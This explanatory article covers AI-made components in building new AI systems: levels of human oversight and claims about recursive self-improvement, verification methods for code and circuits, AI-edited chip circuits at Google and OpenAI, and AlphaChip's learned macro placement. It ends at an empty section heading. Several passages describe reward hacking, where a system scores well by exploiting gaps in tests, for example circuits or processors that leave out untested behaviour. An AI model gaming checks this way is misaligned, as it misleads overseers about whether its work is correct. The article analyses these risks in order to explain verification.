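# AI-made components in the building of new AI systems, and how they are verified

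## What counts as an AI-made component, and the ways it can be checked

AI systems now do some of the work at nearly every stage of building new AI systems. They lay out parts of chips, write the small programs that run on those chips and the code that carries out training, propose designs for neural networks, and generate text that later models learn from. People then have to decide whether to rely on these components. A mathematical proof can answer that for some of them before anyone uses them, but for others the only way to find out is to train a model and see how well it does.

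### The chain that produces a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and the rules for combining them. Producing useful weights takes hardware, several layers of software and a lot of text.

Training an AI system consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), and a graphics processor or similar AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that do this in parallel. Engineers describe the chip's logic in a specialised language, software translates the description into a circuit of logic gates, and further steps set the position of each part on the silicon. One of those steps, macro placement, determines where the chip's large blocks go. Once a factory has made the chip, nobody can change the circuit.

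GPU kernels run on the chip. A kernel is a small program for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and a training run calls the same kernels over and over, so even a slight gain in speed adds up. The training code sits above the kernels. It reads in the data, runs the model on it, measures the error, adjusts the weights, spreads the work over many chips and saves progress. The architecture is the plan of the network, which specifies the operations it applies, their order and their size. Today's leading language models all use some form of one architecture, the Transformer. The data is whatever the model learns from, including web pages, books and computer code. A growing part of it is synthetic data, which another model has written or rewritten.

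The training run brings all of this together. In its first stage, pretraining, the model reads text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The error it makes is the loss:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing tasks well. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Finally, developers evaluate the model by running it on tests to see what it can do.

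OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also divides the work by activity, using a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing it, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing what happened and communicating the findings. An AI system that is good at building code and datasets may still contribute little to deciding what to work on.

A component is a part of an AI system or of the machinery that builds it, such as a circuit, a kernel, a training script, an architecture or a dataset. A successor is a later AI system that contains components from an earlier AI system or was built using them. The two systems need not resemble each other. For example, if a program places the blocks on a chip and developers train a chatbot on the finished chip, the chatbot is the program's successor, even though the program may be unable to write English.

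### Three meanings of "AI building AI"

In the mildest sense, an AI-made component is code that a programmer drafts with AI. The programmer asks a chatbot for a few lines, copies them into an editor and rewrites them until they fit. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dates the copying of short snippets from chatbots to 2023 to 2025. The rewritten code is the programmer's, and it gets the same scrutiny as the programmer's other work.

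In other cases, people use the AI's output without reworking it, though someone sets the goal and may approve the result. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays an example from Anthropic. A data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer hands Claude the report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes up what it did. Any checking then has to come from the tests or from a person reading work they did not do.

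In a closed loop, each AI system makes a component that goes into its successor, without a person approving each round.

Published scales of automation only partly match these cases. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, explains that Anthropic separates "collaboration", in which Claude does large chunks of work under close human direction, from "leading", in which it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. These grades measure how much direction people give, and 吕 notes that Anthropic admits the line between them is partly subjective. Who checks the result matters more for verification, and Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sort the research literature on that basis. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such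 as a test suite judges the changes, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. A closed loop has no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey fall into the human-on-the-loop category.

"Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) properly refers to the closed loop. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic defines the term as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, but some companies apply it to any feedback from AI on the improvement of a model, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell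 University, told the outlet that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Used this broadly, the term also covers drafting tools and no longer distinguishes them from the closed loop.

The strict meaning of recursive self-improvement also requires more than autonomy. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes improving what research produces, such as a faster training procedure, from improving the research process that produced it. Wen (2026), in another survey titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, similarly argues that repeated optimisation counts as recursive improvement only if the gains strengthen the system's ability to make further gains. An AI-written kernel that speeds up the training of the next model is therefore an AI-made component and evidence of one link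 in a loop, but not evidence that the loop has closed.

No laboratory reports full recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic wrote of it, "We are not there yet", and 吕 reports that none of the research work Anthropic later measured reached full autonomy, the top level of its scale. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and the company says it does not yet know how to get to full RSI safely. 吕 writes that Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, also considers full RSI far off, but sees a smaller cycle already under way in which models optimise the systems that serve them. Elon Musk came closest to claiming otherwise when he said of xAI's Grok models that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop", though this still describes people as involved.

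Outsiders have limited means of testing such statements. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff at METR, an independent evaluation group, studied internal evidence on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

### Correct and good

It is easy to confuse whether a component is correct with whether it is good. A correct component meets its specification, a statement of what the component must do that is written independently of how well the finished system performs. It is good if it is better than the alternatives, and showing this requires a measurement and a baseline, which is the existing method that engineers compare the new one with.

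Anthropic has a standing exercise that assesses correctness and speed separately. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks for a version that runs as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A rewrite counts only if it passes those checks, and it is then judged by how fast it runs.

Correctness and performance are separate properties of a component. A kernel that multiplies matrices perfectly but takes twice as long as the existing one is too slow to be useful, while one that skips the last row of the matrix may be very fast but gives the wrong result. Correctness is much harder to define for a dataset or an architecture. One can specify that a dataset contains no duplicates and that every file opens, but not that it makes the model better at chemistry, because that is a claim about the finished system.

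### What each check guarantees

The table lists the main kinds of check, starting with those that give the firmest guarantee.

| Check | What happens | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of correctness | A program checks every step of an argument that the component meets its specification | The component meets the specification on every allowed input |
| Rule check | A mechanical test compares a design with fixed rules and returns yes or no | The design breaks none of those rules, though it may still do the wrong thing |
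| Reference test | The component and a trusted version run on the same inputs, and a program compares the outputs | The two agree on the inputs tried |
| Small-scale trial | Researchers train a small model to predict how a choice will work in a large one | The choice worked at the small size |
| Proxy metric | Researchers take a cheap measurement in place of the quantity that matters | The cheap measurement came out well |
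| Outcome evaluation | Developers judge the component only by how the finished system performs | The whole system did well on the tests it took |

Chen and colleagues similarly rank the signals that steer self-improving systems. Proof checkers rank highest because they are sound, meaning they never accept a false result. Tests and benchmarks come next, "reliable but incomplete", since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Learned judges, which are AI models, come third, and a model's own confidence in its answer ranks lowest.

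The ranking changes if one judges each check by how closely it measures what people want to know. Developers care about the finished system, and only outcome evaluation measures that. But it reveals almost nothing about any single part, because a model may be strong because of its data despite a mediocre architecture. A proof gives certainty about a narrow claim, and any mistake in the specification carries over into it. Chen and colleagues observe that their hierarchy ranks signals for a target someone has already chosen and cannot show whether that target was the right one.

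Proxy metrics fall somewhere in between. Pretraining loss is a typical example. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it cannot measure what reinforcement learning adds later.

A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects a generated item, such as an answer to a mathematics problem. Chen and colleagues use the word only for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness and call learned evaluators judges. Many researchers call both kinds verifiers, so a verifier's strength depends on which kind it is. Any check that produces a score also creates a risk of reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

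### One routine under every check

Suppose an AI system has written a routine that sorts a list of numbers. The specification has two requirements. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a routine that always returns an empty list would meet the specification.

A rule check on a sorting program might confirm that it compiles, takes a list and returns a list, and never opens a network connection. A program can pass all of these checks without sorting the list.

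In a reference test, an engineer sorts 10,000 random lists with both the new routine and a trusted one, then compares the results. If the new routine fails on a fraction p of such lists, the chance that N lists reveal no failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 99% for 10,000 lists, so the test would almost certainly miss the fault. The calculation also covers only lists like those in the test. For example, a common sorting method repeatedly splits a list in half, and some programs find the middle by adding two positions and dividing by two. With ordinary 32-bit integers, the sum becomes too large on lists of more than about a billion items, and short test lists can't reveal this fault, however many are used.

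A proof can show that a sorting routine works on lists of every length. Insertion sort, for example, sorts all the items but one, then puts the remaining item just before the first item larger than it, or at the end if there is none. An empty list is already sorted. If the routine correctly sorts every list of n items, it also sorts every list of n + 1, because after the insertion everything to the left of the new item is no larger than it, everything to the right is larger, and no item has been lost. Repeating this step covers every length. A proof checker can verify this argument line by line, but it verifies only the routine as the proof describes it. If the proof treats integers as unlimited in size, the checker will miss an overflow like the one above.

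The proven routine may still be a poor choice. To sort a million items, insertion sort can need about 500 billion comparisons, while a merge sort baseline needs about 20 million. The number of comparisons is a proxy metric for running time, which also depends on how the program uses memory. A small-scale trial could favor the wrong routine, since insertion sort is often faster on a list of ten items. Reward hacking is also possible. If every list in the speed test is already sorted, a routine that does nothing will get the best time.

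A verifier would check one list at a time, confirming that the output is in order and has as many items as the input, and rejecting any list that fails. This protects each result it checks but gives no assurance about the next one. With outcome evaluation, the engineer puts the routine into service, perhaps in the software that prepares training data, and keeps it if the jobs finish and the resulting model seems fine. A fault that silently dropped one document in a million would probably go undetected.

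### The components

Circuits go through rule checks before manufacture because a fault in finished silicon is permanent. Chip layouts must also obey fixed rules, but researchers dispute whether learned layouts are better than conventional ones, and the answer depends on the baseline. A GPU kernel implements a specified mathematical operation, so it can be tested against a reference and sometimes proved correct. Training code is tested and reviewed, but a mistake in it can weaken a model without producing an error message. Researchers evaluate a network architecture by training it and comparing it with a baseline, because there is no right answer to check it against. Synthetic pretraining text is filtered, but the only way to tell how well the filters work is to evaluate models trained on the remaining text. Machine-written reasoning data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems,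 often ends in an answer that a verifier can check, but the steps before it may still be wrong.

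## Rule checks on AI-designed circuits before manufacture

AI systems now edit the code that describes digital circuits, and companies have used some of these edits in AI chips. The checks a circuit must pass are much older than these systems, and they work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the circuit.

### From Verilog to silicon

Code in a hardware description language, such as Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog, looks like ordinary programming code but describes circuit parts that all operate at once. Most designers work at register-transfer level (RTL). RTL code describes the chip's registers, which are small stores that take a new value at each clock tick, and the logic that computes each new value from the old ones.

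A synthesis program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from a library of ready-made designs called standard cells. Other software then positions the cells and draws the wires to produce the layout, which specifies the exact shapes for each layer of the chip. The handover of the layout to the factory is called tape-out.

A fault found after tape-out is expensive because the company has to correct the design, pay for a new production run and wait for it. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in chip design, estimates that a single error causes months of delay and costs ten million dollars or more. A GPU kernel is software, so a company that finds a fault in one can go back to the previous version the same day.

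Chip makers knew well before AI that testing can miss faults. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong, because a lookup table in the divider lacked five entries. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one in nine billion random divisions, so a test of a billion had roughly a 90% chance of missing it. The fault cost Intel $475 million, and Intel and its rival AMD began using mathematical proof to verify their arithmetic circuits.

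Verification now takes up much of the work on a new chip. Experts cited by 虎嗅网 say that writing the RTL code and verifying its function can take 12 to 14 months of a two-year project for a complex chip. ChipAgents, which sells AI agents to chip designers, says verification alone takes about 60% of engineering time. Chip companies are also slow to trust new tools. In a typical trial of a chip-design agent, fewer than ten people use it for a year or more before the company decides whether to go further.

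### What each check covers

In simulation, engineers run the described circuit on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with those of a trusted model. This is a reference test, so it covers only the inputs tried, but it is the engineers' main way of checking whether they described the right circuit.

Logical equivalence checking determines whether two versions of a circuit always give the same outputs for the same inputs. Engineers use it to compare the RTL with the netlist synthesized from it, or a circuit before and after an edit. A pass proves the new version correct only relative to the older one, so any mistake in the older version's logic is also in the new one.

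Static timing analysis adds up the delays of the gates and wires along the paths between registers. It checks that each signal arrives before the next clock tick, but not so early that it disturbs a value still in use. The analysis needs no test inputs, and engineers repeat it for different temperatures, voltages and manufacturing variations. It doesn't check the logic, so a circuit that subtracts when it should add will pass if its timing is correct. Engineers also tell the software to ignore paths that they believe the chip never uses, and if they are wrong, the analysis can miss a real fault.

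Design rule checking compares the shapes in the layout with the factory's rules, such as the minimum width of a wire or the minimum gap between two wires. The factory may be unable to make a layout that breaks these rules. Passing the check doesn't rule out other errors, such as a wire running to the wrong gate.

In the layout-versus-schematic check, software works out which transistors and connections the shapes in the layout form, then compares them with the netlist. A layout that passes matches the netlist, including any mistakes the netlist contains.

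The three checks on timing and layout are rule checks, and a useless circuit can pass all of them. Simulation and equivalence checking test whether a circuit works as intended, such as whether an adder rewritten by an AI system still adds correctly.

### An equivalence check on one output bit

Suppose a circuit adds three bits, a, b and c. The result can be as large as 3, so it needs two output bits. The higher one, the carry, is 1 when at least two of the inputs are 1. An engineer might write it as

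(a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)

which takes five gates with two inputs each. An AI system proposes a different formula:

(a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. This version takes four gates, and the adder already computes a XOR b for its lower output bit, so the carry needs only three more. A second proposal is smaller still, at two gates:

c AND (a OR b)

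With three inputs there are only eight cases, so a program can compare all of them.

| a | b | c | Original | Four-gate version | Two-gate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four-gate version is equivalent to the original, but the two-gate version is wrong in one row, and a simulation that skipped that row would pass it. This matters more when a machine designs the circuit, because a search that rewards small circuits will tend to favour those that leave out whatever the tests don't check, which is a form of reward hacking.

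Checking every case soon becomes impractical. Two 32-bit numbers have about 18 quintillion combinations, which would take a computer about 585 years to check at a billion per second. A solver can reach the same result without checking each one. The checking software connects both circuits to the same inputs and feeds their outputs into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only if they differ. The solver then searches for an input that makes this gate output 1.

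The four-gate version has only two cases to check. If a and b are equal, a XOR b is 0 and both formulas reduce to a, whatever c is. If a and b differ, a AND b is 0 and both formulas reduce to c. The outputs therefore always match. Solvers work similarly on thousands of gates. They fix a value, follow its consequences and, when they reach a contradiction, record a rule that excludes every other input that would fail for the same reason. Given the two-gate version, a solver would return a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, and an engineer could confirm the fault by running that case.

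Formal verification covers every case but may not finish in a reasonable time, while simulation covers a shrinking share of cases as circuits get wider. Müller, Nadeem and Drechsler describe this trade-off in *Scalability Matters*. They split a processor's arithmetic unit into its separate instructions and showed that, for the basic ones, proof effort grows only polynomially with the width of the numbers. Their checks were practical at up to 128 bits. The basic instructions include addition and comparison but not multiplication, which is much harder for automatic provers and is the operation AI chips perform most.

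### When an edit changes the timing

The carry circuit has no memory, since its output depends only on its present inputs. Most circuits on a chip contain registers, and if an AI system moves or removes a register, it changes when results appear.

郑 (2026), in *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, gives the example of a multiplier that used to deliver its result after two clock cycles and now takes one. If the surrounding circuits still collect the result on the second cycle, the faster multiplier may not be a safe replacement. The removed register may also have held each finished result until the next circuit was ready for it. Without that register, a new request could overwrite a result that is still waiting. A test that sends numbers through without pauses would not reveal this problem.

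Sequential equivalence checking can compare a circuit with an edited version whose timing has been deliberately changed. It starts both versions from their reset state, matches up what each one stores, and tries to prove that every permitted sequence of inputs leads to acceptable behaviour. Engineers have to define "acceptable" because the timing differs. The prover may run out of time or memory if there are too many states to consider. The result is then unknown, and engineers have to simplify the problem or fall back on simulation.

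### AlphaEvolve's edit to a Google chip

In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* introduced a system of the same name, in which language models propose changes to code and automatic tests score them. The system had rewritten the Verilog code of an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, removing unneeded bits. Google had put the change into an upcoming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), its chip for training and running AI models.

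Google has not published the circuit, but a circuit that adds up 16 products of unsigned 8-bit numbers shows how a bit can be unnecessary. The sum never exceeds 16 × 255 × 255 = 1,040,400, which fits in 20 bits. If the designers allowed 24, the top four bits are always 0. Removing them saves gates, and an equivalence check can prove that it doesn't change any result. If the bits are unnecessary only for the inputs that the designers expect, the checker needs an explicit assumption about which inputs can occur. If that assumption is wrong, the proof no longer guarantees that the smaller circuit gives the same results.

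The announcement gives no figure for the saving. It describes the checks only as "robust verification methods" that a proposal must pass to confirm that the circuit still works correctly. That phrase could mean a full equivalence proof or a large set of simulations, which give very different levels of assurance.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. The update does not name any checks or give measurements for these circuits, and it is unclear whether Dean meant the 2025 edit or another one. Outsiders must therefore rely on Google's statement that its chips contain AI-made circuits, and cannot judge how much those circuits help.

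### OpenAI's circuits in Jalapeño and AMD chips

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is for inference, which means running models that have already been trained. OpenAI designed it with the chip company Broadcom, which handled the silicon implementation, and reports nine months from initial design to tape-out (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives about 16 months, counting from the hiring of the first team.

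*Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes the models' work on the circuits. The work began in early 2025 with o3-mini, according to 郑, or GPT-4o, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026). The models tried different logic for the same operation, moved work between clock cycles, let several operations share hardware and reduced the data that registers had to hold. One multiplier became about 15% smaller and went from two clock cycles to one. An adder also shrank by about 15% but still takes two cycles. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes together cut the area of the vector unit, which works on lists of numbers, by about 13% and that of the matrix unit by about 10%.

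These percentages refer to standard-cell area, the total area of the gates. This is a proxy for the space and power the finished circuit needs, because wires and the extra gates to drive them are added later. 虎嗅网 notes that a design that looks better after synthesis is often no better once software has placed and wired it, and finding out can take days. For example, sharing one adder between two distant parts of a chip saves gates but needs longer wires.

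虎嗅网 reports that Jalapeño went through the standard design tools for final approval before manufacture, and OpenAI says that tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements. Working silicon is good evidence that the new multiplier functions at the intended speed, but weaker evidence for the 15% saving, because the saving is relative to a circuit that OpenAI replaced. 郑 points out that OpenAI has not published the netlists from before and after the change. With both netlists, anyone with suitable software could rerun the equivalence check and measure the area.

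Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, an outside analysis firm, visited OpenAI's laboratory and benchmarked the whole chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems OpenAI compared it with, though TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño Benchmark Promises Faster, Cheaper AI* stresses that OpenAI produced these figures itself. Benchmarking the whole chip can't separate the effect of the AI-made circuits from that of the memory, the network or the software.

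OpenAI's models have since worked on AMD chip designs that AMD's engineers had already refined for years. For parts of AMD's leading graphics processor, OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in a combined measure of power, performance and area, but it has not given separate figures for the three. AMD has included some of the changes in a design that it recently sent to manufacture. OpenAI says that after each edit, tools from the design-software company Synopsys tested whether the circuit block still behaved as before and measured the trade-offs. It has not said which equivalence checks the tools ran or how they handled changes in timing.

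A checker can compare an edited circuit with the original, but has only a written specification to check a circuit designed from scratch. OpenAI tested models on both kinds of task with two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, in 9,881 scored runs. A design scored zero if it failed the functional tests or took up more than 16 times the original area. Otherwise the score depended on how many instructions it completed per clock cycle and on its estimated clock speed. All five models did better when they designed a processor from the specification than when they edited the existing one. This may be partly because the new designs could leave out performance counters and some of the original processor's instructions without failing a test.

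## How reinforcement learning places the blocks of a chip

After engineers settle a circuit's logic, they have to position its parts on the silicon. Since 2020, Google has given some of that work to a program trained with reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind named the program AlphaChip in 2024, in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

### The macro placement problem

Designers divide a large chip into dozens of sections, called blocks, and lay out each one separately. Most parts in a block are standard cells, which are small logic gates. The rest are macros, which are much larger ready-made components, mostly memories. A block of a Google TPU can have a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. Engineers place the macros first, and the cells have to fit into the remaining space.

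If two connected macros sit at opposite ends of a block, the wire between them is long. A signal takes longer to cross it and may arrive after the next clock tick, and the chip uses more energy each time the signal changes. But packing everything tightly causes congestion. Too many wires then have to run through the same strip of silicon, and some have to take detours or don't fit at all.

Trying every layout is impossible. Ten macros can go on a grid of 30 by 30 cells in about 3 × 10²⁹ ways if we ignore their sizes, and a computer that checked a billion layouts per second would need about ten trillion years. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the *Nature* paper on Google's method, puts the number of ways to place 1,000 objects on 1,000 grid cells above 10²⁵⁰⁰, compared with a figure of 10³⁶⁰ for the board game Go. *An Updated Assessment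 of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) classifies the problem as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm finds the best layout in a reasonable time for every large circuit.

Older software places standard cells well because it can treat each one as a point with no area and solve for all the positions at once. Macros are too big to treat this way, so engineers placed them by hand, waited up to 72 hours for design software to evaluate the result, and tried again, often for months.

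### From netlist to layout

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. For AlphaChip, an action is putting one macro in one place.

First, software groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters, keeping closely connected cells together. It also divides the block's area into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average and at most 128 of either. TILOS, a research institute led from the University of California, San Diego, explains that the grid limits the number of possible layouts so that training can finish in a reasonable time.

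The program then represents the netlist as a graph. Each macro and each cluster is a node, and an edge joins two nodes that exchange signals. In the published method, the weight of an edge depends on how many registers lie between its ends. The weight is 1 if there are none and halves with each register, so three registers give 1/8. Beyond four registers, there is no edge. This makes sense because a signal that stops at several registers has several clock ticks to make the journey. Cheng and colleagues found that the code Google later released counts only direct connections.

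A graph neural network turns the graph into lists of numbers that the rest of the program can use. Each node starts with its type, width, height, position and connections. The network computes new numbers for each edge from the nodes at its ends, then new numbers for each node from the average of its edges. It repeats both steps, and after three rounds the numbers for a macro reflect parts up to three connections away.

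AlphaChip places the largest macros first, while there is still room for them. For each macro, a second network, called the policy, gives every grid cell a probability. A mask removes the cells where the macro would overlap another one or fill part of the grid beyond 60%. The program picks one of the remaining cells at random, weighted by these probabilities. The mask is in effect a rule check inside the generator, since it prevents some illegal layouts.

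Once all the macros are in place, a force-directed method positions the clusters. It treats each connection as a spring that pulls its two ends together, adds a force that pushes overlapping parts apart, and moves the clusters a little at a time.

The program receives a reward only once the layout is complete. Every earlier step earns zero, which makes it hard to tell which placements were good. The fifth macro placed may cause congestion that appears only after the hundredth. A value network therefore estimates the final reward from the partial layout. If the actual reward beats the estimate, training raises the probability of the choices that led to it, and otherwise lowers it. The training method, proximal policy optimization, also discourages large changes in these probabilities. For example, if a choice had a probability of 0.10, the program gains nothing in that round from raising it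 above 0.12.

### Pre-training on twenty blocks

Google's researchers trained AlphaChip in stages so that it could use what it learned from earlier blocks on new ones. They first trained the graph network to predict the scores of 10,000 layouts, 2,000 for each of five TPU blocks. They then pre-trained the whole system on twenty TPU blocks for 48 hours.

The pre-trained system can lay out a new block in less than a second. For better results, the researchers fine-tuned it by continuing its training on that block alone. Not counting pre-training, this took up to six hours on 16 workers, each with one graphics processor and ten ordinary processors.

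On Ariane, an open-source processor, the pre-trained system settled on a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than one trained from scratch. *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* (Goldie, 2025), a dissertation by one of the method's two lead authors, reports that only about one in ten runs from scratch settled on a solution, while nearly all the pre-trained runs did. In a longer test on a TPU block, pre-training saved time, but both versions reached similar quality after about 60 hours.

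### The proxy cost

The reward is the negative of a cost with three parts:

R = −(wire length + λ · congestion + γ · density)

The 2021 paper sets both weights, λ and γ, to 0.01.

To estimate wire length, the program looks at each net, a set of pins that one signal has to connect. It draws the smallest rectangle around the pins and adds the width to the height, which gives half the perimeter:

HPWL = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

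Suppose a net has pins at (0,0), (3,1) and (1,4). The x values run from 0 to 3 and the y values from 0 to 4, so the half-perimeter wire length is 3 + 4 = 7. A real wire could be that short, with branches of length 2, 2 and 3 running from a junction at (1,1) to the three pins.

With more pins, the estimate can be too low. For four pins at the corners of a square with sides of 4, the half-perimeter is 8, but the shortest wiring that runs only horizontally and vertically is 12. Google's formula corrects for this with a factor that grows with the number of pins. The formula in the paper also adds 1 to the width and 1 to the height, which would make the three-pin example 9. TILOS's *Our Progress* describes the released code as simply adding the width and the height.

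To estimate congestion, the program draws a simple route for every net and adds up how much of each grid cell's wiring space the routes use. The congestion score is the average over the most crowded 10% of cells. Density measures how full the grid cells are.

The weights in the paper and those in the released code set quite different training targets. For eight runs on Ariane, Goldie reports average values of about 0.12 for wire length, 0.97 for congestion and 0.57 for density. With the published weights, the total cost is 0.12 + 0.0097 + 0.0057, or about 0.135, and wire length makes up nearly 90% of it. But the released code uses a weight of 0.5 for congestion and 1 for density, according to TILOS's *Proxy Cost Computation in Circuit Training*, and Google engineers told the institute that they use 0.5 for both internally. With the weights in the released code, wire length would account for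 only about 10% of the cost of the same layouts.

In Google's tests on one TPU block, raising the congestion weight from 0.01 to 0.1 cut horizontal congestion from 0.30% to 0.06% and roughly halved the total delay beyond the timing limits, but made the wires about 5.5% longer. Raising the weight to 1 made the wires longer still and the timing worse than at 0.1. The best of the three settings for that block was 0.1, ten times the published value.

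### Why the program trains on a proxy

Chip designers ultimately want low power, a small area and signals that arrive on time. None of these can be reliably determined until software has placed every cell and routed the wires. Global routing plans roughly where each wire will run, and detailed routing then fixes its exact path.

Running the industrial placement and routing tools on every layout would take far too long for training, which needs tens of thousands of layouts. In slides for a conference on chip layout, the chip-design specialist Groeneveld roughly estimated that these tools take four to eight hours per layout, while computing the proxy cost takes about one second. At one second each, 25,000 layouts take about seven hours. At six hours each, they would take 17 years, or just over a year with 16 machines running at once.

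A fast proxy is useful only if it tracks the real measurements. Goldie recommends combining several fast measures, because a program that trains on a single one may learn to exploit its errors. Even a combination can miss problems. A later public contest in macro placement scored entries on a similar sum of wire length, density and congestion. In *How team Archgen Ranked First*, naveenvenkat, a member of the winning team, warns that a layout can look clean and still fail in detailed routing because narrow channels have too little room for the wires.

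### What Google reported

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that their method produces layouts in under six hours that match or beat human ones on all key measures, including power, performance and area. They tested it on five TPU blocks that it had not trained on. One baseline was the layout that Google's engineers had refined by hand over several months for the previous TPU. The table gives the manual result first and AlphaChip's second, and lower is better in every column. The timing column shows how late the slowest signal arrives, in trillionths of a second.

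| Block | Worst timing miss (ps) | Area (mm²) | Power (W) | Wire length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 → 84 | 1.681 → 1.682 | 3.74 → 3.59 | 51.12 → 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 → 59 | 0.830 → 0.695 | 3.56 → 3.13 | 62.92 → 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 → 11 | 0.870 → 0.868 | 1.42 → 1.38 | 20.74 → 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 → 52 | 0.948 → 0.943 | 2.17 → 2.21 | 29.16 → 28.50 |
| 5 | 107 → 68 | 1.481 → 1.472 | 3.23 → 3.28 | 37.99 → 36.59 |

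AlphaChip's worst timing miss was smaller than the manual layout's on all five blocks, but most of the other differences are slight, except on block 2. The manual layout had a smaller total of all timing misses on three blocks and less horizontal congestion on four. The results can fairly be called "comparable", but whether AlphaChip's are "superior" depends on which measure matters most.

The other main baseline was RePlAce, an academic placement program that finishes in under an hour. Google judged its layouts unusable on three of the five blocks because of late signals or congestion. RePlAce still had the shortest wires on three blocks. Wire length alone is a poor guide to timing. On block 5, RePlAce's wires were 13% shorter than AlphaChip's, but its slowest signal was 156 picoseconds late, compared with 68 for AlphaChip.

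All of these figures were measured after global routing but before detailed routing, so they are closer to the finished chip than the proxy cost is, but not final. Goldie describes two blocks that went through detailed routing. For one from the fourth TPU generation, an outside contractor finished routing both the learned layout and the manual one, and the learned layout met every requirement with slightly better results. On a block of the next generation, the contractor measured small timing misses before detailed routing and none afterwards, and did not move any macros. This is encouraging, but two blocks are too few to establish how well the proxy cost predicts final quality in general.

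Google refined the layouts produced by reinforcement learning before manufacturing the chips. In the first production run, engineers followed AlphaChip with simulated annealing, an older method that makes small random changes and mostly keeps those that help. This step shortened the wires by about another 1% and improved the macros' orientations, which AlphaChip didn't choose. Google later replaced it with a simpler step that takes a few minutes.

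Google reports that AlphaChip has since placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of Trillium, the sixth generation. By the company's figures, it reduced wire length by 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% respectively, compared with layouts by Google's human experts. Goldie adds that seven of AlphaChip's layouts went into Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres, and that Google also used it for Ironwood, the TPU announced in April 2025. The chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced chips and says it has made design work more efficient.

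These deployments show that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough to manufacture, since they had to pass the usual checks before tape-out. Other researchers dispute that the method beats older placement software. The percentages for the three TPU generations come from the company that developed the method, and they measure wire length, one of the quantities AlphaChip is trained to reduce. Google DeepMind says the layouts led to faster chips, but its announcement gives no matching figures for speed or power.

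## The dispute over whether the learned chip layouts are better

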